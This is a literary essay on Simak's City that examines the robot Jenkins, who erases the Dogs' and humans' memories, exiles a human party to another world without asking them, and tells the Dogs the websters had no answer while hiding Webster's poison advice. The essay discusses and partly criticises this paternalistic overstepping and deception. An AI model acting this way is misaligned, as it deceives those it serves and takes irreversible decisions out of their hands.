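At first the Dogs knew what human beings were. In "Aesop", Jenkins remembers that they built houses for people and looked forward to the day when a man would pat their heads and call them good and faithful servants. Jenkins came to think this was wrong, because the Dogs were already behaving better than people had. Over many years he suppressed the legends and blurred the Dogs' memories, until "websters" was the only name they knew for human beings. Early in the story a wolf asks what a man is, and a bear, who has picked up the word from a Dog, can't tell him.

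Jenkins censored the humans too. He took away their weapons and made them forget that weapons existed. He revised the books he could save and burned the rest, then taught people to read again from a library without war or history, because he believed history is hatred.

Webster never asked for any of this, and he was content to let the Dogs keep their stories about man. Jenkins found that the stories kept the Dogs waiting for a master. This confirms Webster's fear of their reverence, but it means he was wrong to be so calm about the legend.

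Jenkins believes he has left the Dogs alone, and in their daily affairs he has. In "Hobbies" he still taught the pups, wrote down what they heard from the Cobblies and sent recommendations to their Council. By "Aesop" they manage without him. Their Canons forbid killing, and they run feeding stations for the wild animals and send them robot doctors. A Dog named Joshua has tried to travel back in time to check Jenkins's stories, but found no past to visit, only a different world behind each moment, like the next link in a chain. Joshua privately thinks Jenkins's mind is failing, and Jenkins knows this but doesn't argue. Yet Jenkins has decided what a whole people will remember, which interferes with them much more than a few orders would have.

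### A servant as guardian

Jenkins is not a neutral observer, though SF Encyclopedia describes him as left to "monitor the forced Evolution" of the Dogs. He calls himself a Webster robot and goes to the humans' yearly picnic as one of the family. He wonders whether the Websters would have liked whatever he does, and thinks of this habit as the mark they left on him. Erasing them from memory makes him feel like a traitor. SF Encyclopedia also finds his manner in the earlier tales uncomfortably close to that of Stepin Fetchit, a film actor known for playing servile comic roles. The servility at least fits his character, since in "Hobbies" he is a servant who has become a master and wants to be a servant again.

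Jenkins's divided loyalty helps him as a guardian. If he cared only for the Dogs, he might have left the cave people in Europe, and if he cared only for humans, he would have let the Dogs go on worshipping them. He would love to tell the Dogs the truth, but he holds back as a service to Jon Webster. When he nearly lets slip to Joshua that dogs were once pets, he stops and silently assures Webster that he has not given him away. Webster wanted to free the Dogs from human influence, but five thousand years later he still influences them through a robot who cannot stop trying to please him.

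### Peter's bow

The peace in "Aesop" is real but depends on supervision. The wolf complains that the paste at the feeding stations doesn't taste like meat, then hastily explains that his grandfather told him so. The bear wants some trout. A weasel longs for the blood of mice but holds back because it fears the Dogs and the many animals who would report it. There are also too many animals, now that predators don't hunt and robots cure the sick, and Joshua hopes to find empty worlds for them.

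Peter, a young webster, is whittling a stick at a feeding station. The wolf earlier described a webster who asked for a job there, though any robot could do it, because he was tired of wandering about with nothing to do. Peter has worked out how to throw his stick with another stick and a string, and he calls it a kind of game. The bow has returned as a hobby, as it did with Tom. A squirrel dares Peter to hit a robin, and the arrow kills it. Peter is horrified, because he has never aimed at anything living before. The wolf eats the robin to hide the evidence and offers to kill the squirrel before it can tell Jenkins. Peter forbids this and sets out to confess.

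Meanwhile a Cobbly has broken through from another world and is killing animals without eating them or leaving a wound. It kills the wolf as he walks with Peter. Peter's arrows have no effect and his bow snaps, so he attacks the creature with his bare hands. It has never met such hatred, and it flees in terror by thinking a kind of spell that takes it home. Jenkins arrives in time to learn the spell, because the Dogs have given him a new body, made by the wild robots, that can sense other minds.

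### Why Jenkins takes the humans away

Jenkins makes up his mind mainly because of the bow, before he knows about the Cobbly. He accepts that Peter may have meant no harm. But he is frightened because people always look for ways to strike harder and farther than teeth or claws can, and he believes the bow will lead to the atomic bomb. He had removed every trace of weapons from people's minds, and one of them invented the bow anyway. Jenkins used to wonder whether humanity had merely taken a wrong turn in its earliest days, but he now decides that it can follow only one path. Any human could do what Peter did, so punishing Peter would not be enough.

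Jenkins goes to the mutants for help and finds their castle empty, with an inner door that opens on a desert under a blue sun. He then deals with the problem alone. At the picnic he invites the websters to play a guessing game and passes the Cobbly's spell into their minds. Nothing seems to happen, except that a daisy is growing where there was a different flower. The whole party has left the Earth, though the websters don't know it. Jenkins has packed seeds for them and means to tell them soon where they are. He has also promised to show Peter how to make stronger bowstrings. In the new world they may live as they like, and he asks God to help the Cobblies.

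Sýkora thinks the story means that humans have an inborn habit of solving problems by killing. He sees their exile as a compromise that lets humanity survive by repeating its history in one world after another. Vredenburgh draws on the same tale for his view that people are dangerous. Jenkins supports this view more firmly than the events do. In about four thousand years among the Dogs, the only human killing that Simak shows is an accident. The wolf, raised under the Canons, is far readier to commit deliberate murder, which Peter prevents. The Cobbly has killed more animals than either of them, and only Peter's hatred drives it away.

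Jenkins should also have doubted that there is only one road, since he could remember serving the Websters in the time of "Paradise", when people had long since stopped killing one another.

Jenkins still has a good argument. Wolves may be more willing to kill, but unlike wolves, people can invent weapons and teach others to use them, and at the picnic the young people can hardly wait to try the bows. Webster would also point out that this is why he wanted complete separation. But what Jenkins does also resembles the sealing of Geneva in that he decides the future of several hundred people without asking them, and he protects the Dogs by leaving the danger with the creatures of the neighboring world.

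### Ants and poisoned bait

"The Simple Way" takes place about ten thousand years after "Hobbies". The Dogs can now reach other worlds, and they hold a lottery to decide which animals must move there. They explain this kindly, but a raccoon named Archie has run away from the lottery, and he can't go near a feeding station because the wardens would catch him. His robot has just left him to work on the Building, which was no bigger than Webster House a hundred years ago and is now the size of a city.

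A Dog named Homer crosses the river to ask the wild robots why they are putting up the building. A very old robot named Andrew tells him that ants are the builders. They descend from the colony that the mutant Joe kept for his amusement. According to the plot summary on the Simak Bibliography page for *The Simple Way*, Joe one day broke the dome that covered the colony and scattered the ants with his foot. Andrew also tells Homer that websters taught dogs to speak. Homer stiffens and says that the Dogs learned by themselves.

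Andrew supposes that Jenkins made the Dogs afraid of the robots, because robots preserve the memory of man and the Dogs had to make their own start. He thinks the Dogs and the robots would have done better together. If he is right, Jenkins's secrecy did the Dogs practical harm, because the robots knew about the ants, while the Dogs learn who is taking over their world only when one of them is worried enough to break an old habit and ask.

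Jenkins, who has come back to Earth, wakes Jon Webster and asks him what to do about ants. Webster suggests poisoned bait. His answer justifies his worst fear, since the first advice a human gives the Dogs after ten thousand years is how to kill. Jenkins tells the Dogs that the websters had no answer, and they leave the Earth to the ants.

Sýkora writes that the Dogs and the other animals go because they will not break their highest rule, against killing. This credits the Dogs with a choice that Jenkins made for them. They never hear of the poison, and they might not have refused it. In "Aesop" the wolf remarks that the Dogs are trying to develop a better flea powder, despite all the Canons say about sparing life. Archie, who is tormented by fleas, is kinder to insects and wonders whether someone could reason with them, or settle them on a reservation and feed them there.

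The strongest defence of Jenkins's silence is Tyler Webster's reasoning in "Paradise", when he considers shooting Fowler. He imagines people saying that he was right, that he deserves a medal, and that they should deal with the mutants next. One justified killing would become a precedent for others. The Dogs' peace might have been just as fragile if they had started by poisoning an enemy that could build a city. Tyler and Jenkins both refused to kill, and as a result first humanity and then the Dogs lost their life on Earth. Jenkins's decision, the most admirable in the Dogs' history, therefore follows a human example, although he made sure that the Dogs would know nothing about it.

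The sealing worked only too well. While Webster sleeps, dead leaves blow along the streets of Geneva, and nobody is there to see or hear them.

"Epilog" makes the loss of the Earth look worse, because the ants, to whom the Dogs gave up their world, have died out. Jenkins could not have known this would happen when he rejected the poison. Sýkora reports that Simak was reluctant to add to the series because he felt that the eight tales completed the history of the Websters and the Dogs, so he wrote the ninth about Jenkins. The robot has stayed behind at Webster House, on an Earth that almost every other creature has left. Inside the ants' Building, he finds carvings of a foot kicking over an anthill. Unlike the Dogs, the ants never forgot their maker, and they remembered him for his cruelty. Finally, the robots who went to the stars come back and take Jenkins with them.

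### How the Dogs judge "Hobbies"

The Dog editor of *City* has no doubt that Dogs composed "Hobbies". In the Notes on the Sixth Tale, he sees its deep feeling and interest in ethics as typical of their myths. A scholar named Tige disagrees with nearly everyone and finds the firmest evidence that human beings existed in this story, pointing out that its Dogs already tell tales about people by the fire. The scene in which Ebenezer worships Webster disturbs the scholars and has caused some particularly bitter quarrels.

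Bounce, another scholar, asks in his book *The Myth of Man* whether man might in time have become as great as the Dog by taking a different path. Jenkins considered almost the same question in "Aesop" and decided that man never had another path. Bounce leaves the question open but assumes that Dogs are the standard of greatness. Webster, listening to the people of Geneva running in the street, thought them guilty of much the same vanity. Alan Brown, in Reactor's *Gone to the Dogs*, calls these scholarly notes his favorite frame for a book of linked stories, and much of their comedy comes from the Dogs' confidence.

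The Notes also contain the best evidence that Webster's gamble succeeded. In his introduction to the first tale, the editor has to explain what killing is and warns readers that the idea will offend their reason. Rover, the most sceptical of the scholars, thinks the idea could never have arisen in a culture like the Dogs'. The weasel in "Aesop" kept the peace out of fear. These later Dogs can hardly imagine breaking it, though they may be wrong about themselves, as they are about the stars.

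The Dogs lost their history in exchange for this innocence. Tige concludes from "Aesop" that someone deliberately removed man from the Dogs' memory, and he suspects the motive was less unselfish than Jenkins thinks, because forgetting man spared the Dogs' dignity. Few of his colleagues believe him, and they may never be able to check. The Notes on the Eighth Tale mention a closed world inhabited by ants. If that world is the original Earth, Geneva and Webster House are out of reach, along with any proof that humans once lived there.

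### Better than people, or only different

Critics disagree about what kind of successors the Dogs are. Kelly treats them as the superior species, while Ewald concentrates on the unworthiness of people. Sharp similarly writes that humanity "fails one test after another" and that the Dogs inherit the world. That is true of "Hobbies", but it leaves out that the Dogs later lose the world too. Writing in *Black Gate*, Vredenburgh calls *City* a book conceived in "anger and despair", which helps explain why he stresses the danger from people more than the merits of the Dogs.

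Sýkora questions the comparison itself. He distinguishes a posthuman reading, which looks for something other than the human, from a posthumanist one, which breaks down the boundary between the two. In his view, the Dogs carry on ideals that humans held but never reached, which makes them better than people by a human standard but much less different from them than Webster hoped. This reading fits the Dogs' rule against killing very well but fits their listening to the Cobblies badly, since people had dismissed such things as superstition, and Homer tells Andrew that the Dogs went beyond mere facts long ago.

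Sýkora reports that Gerry Canavan compares *City* with Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Galápagos* (1985), in which the last humans evolve into animals resembling sea lions. Both books look back on the end of humanity from the far future. Vonnegut's creatures have brains too small to do much harm. Simak sets himself a harder task, because his Dogs stay intelligent and still have to live in peace. They manage it with the help of a robot who edits their past and hides a weapon from them.

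The stories support Kelly on one point, since the later Dogs seem to have given up killing more completely than people ever did. In most other respects the Dogs seem different from people but not clearly better. They are proud of their species, and they send other animals into exile by lot. They also depend on servants. In "Hobbies", when Ebenezer's robot Shadow scolds him for chasing the rabbit, Jenkins tells Shadow that he is only Ebenezer's hands, not an individual. Shadow threatens to run away to the wild robots. The Dogs hope to include every animal in their brotherhood but do not think of including the robots who do their work.
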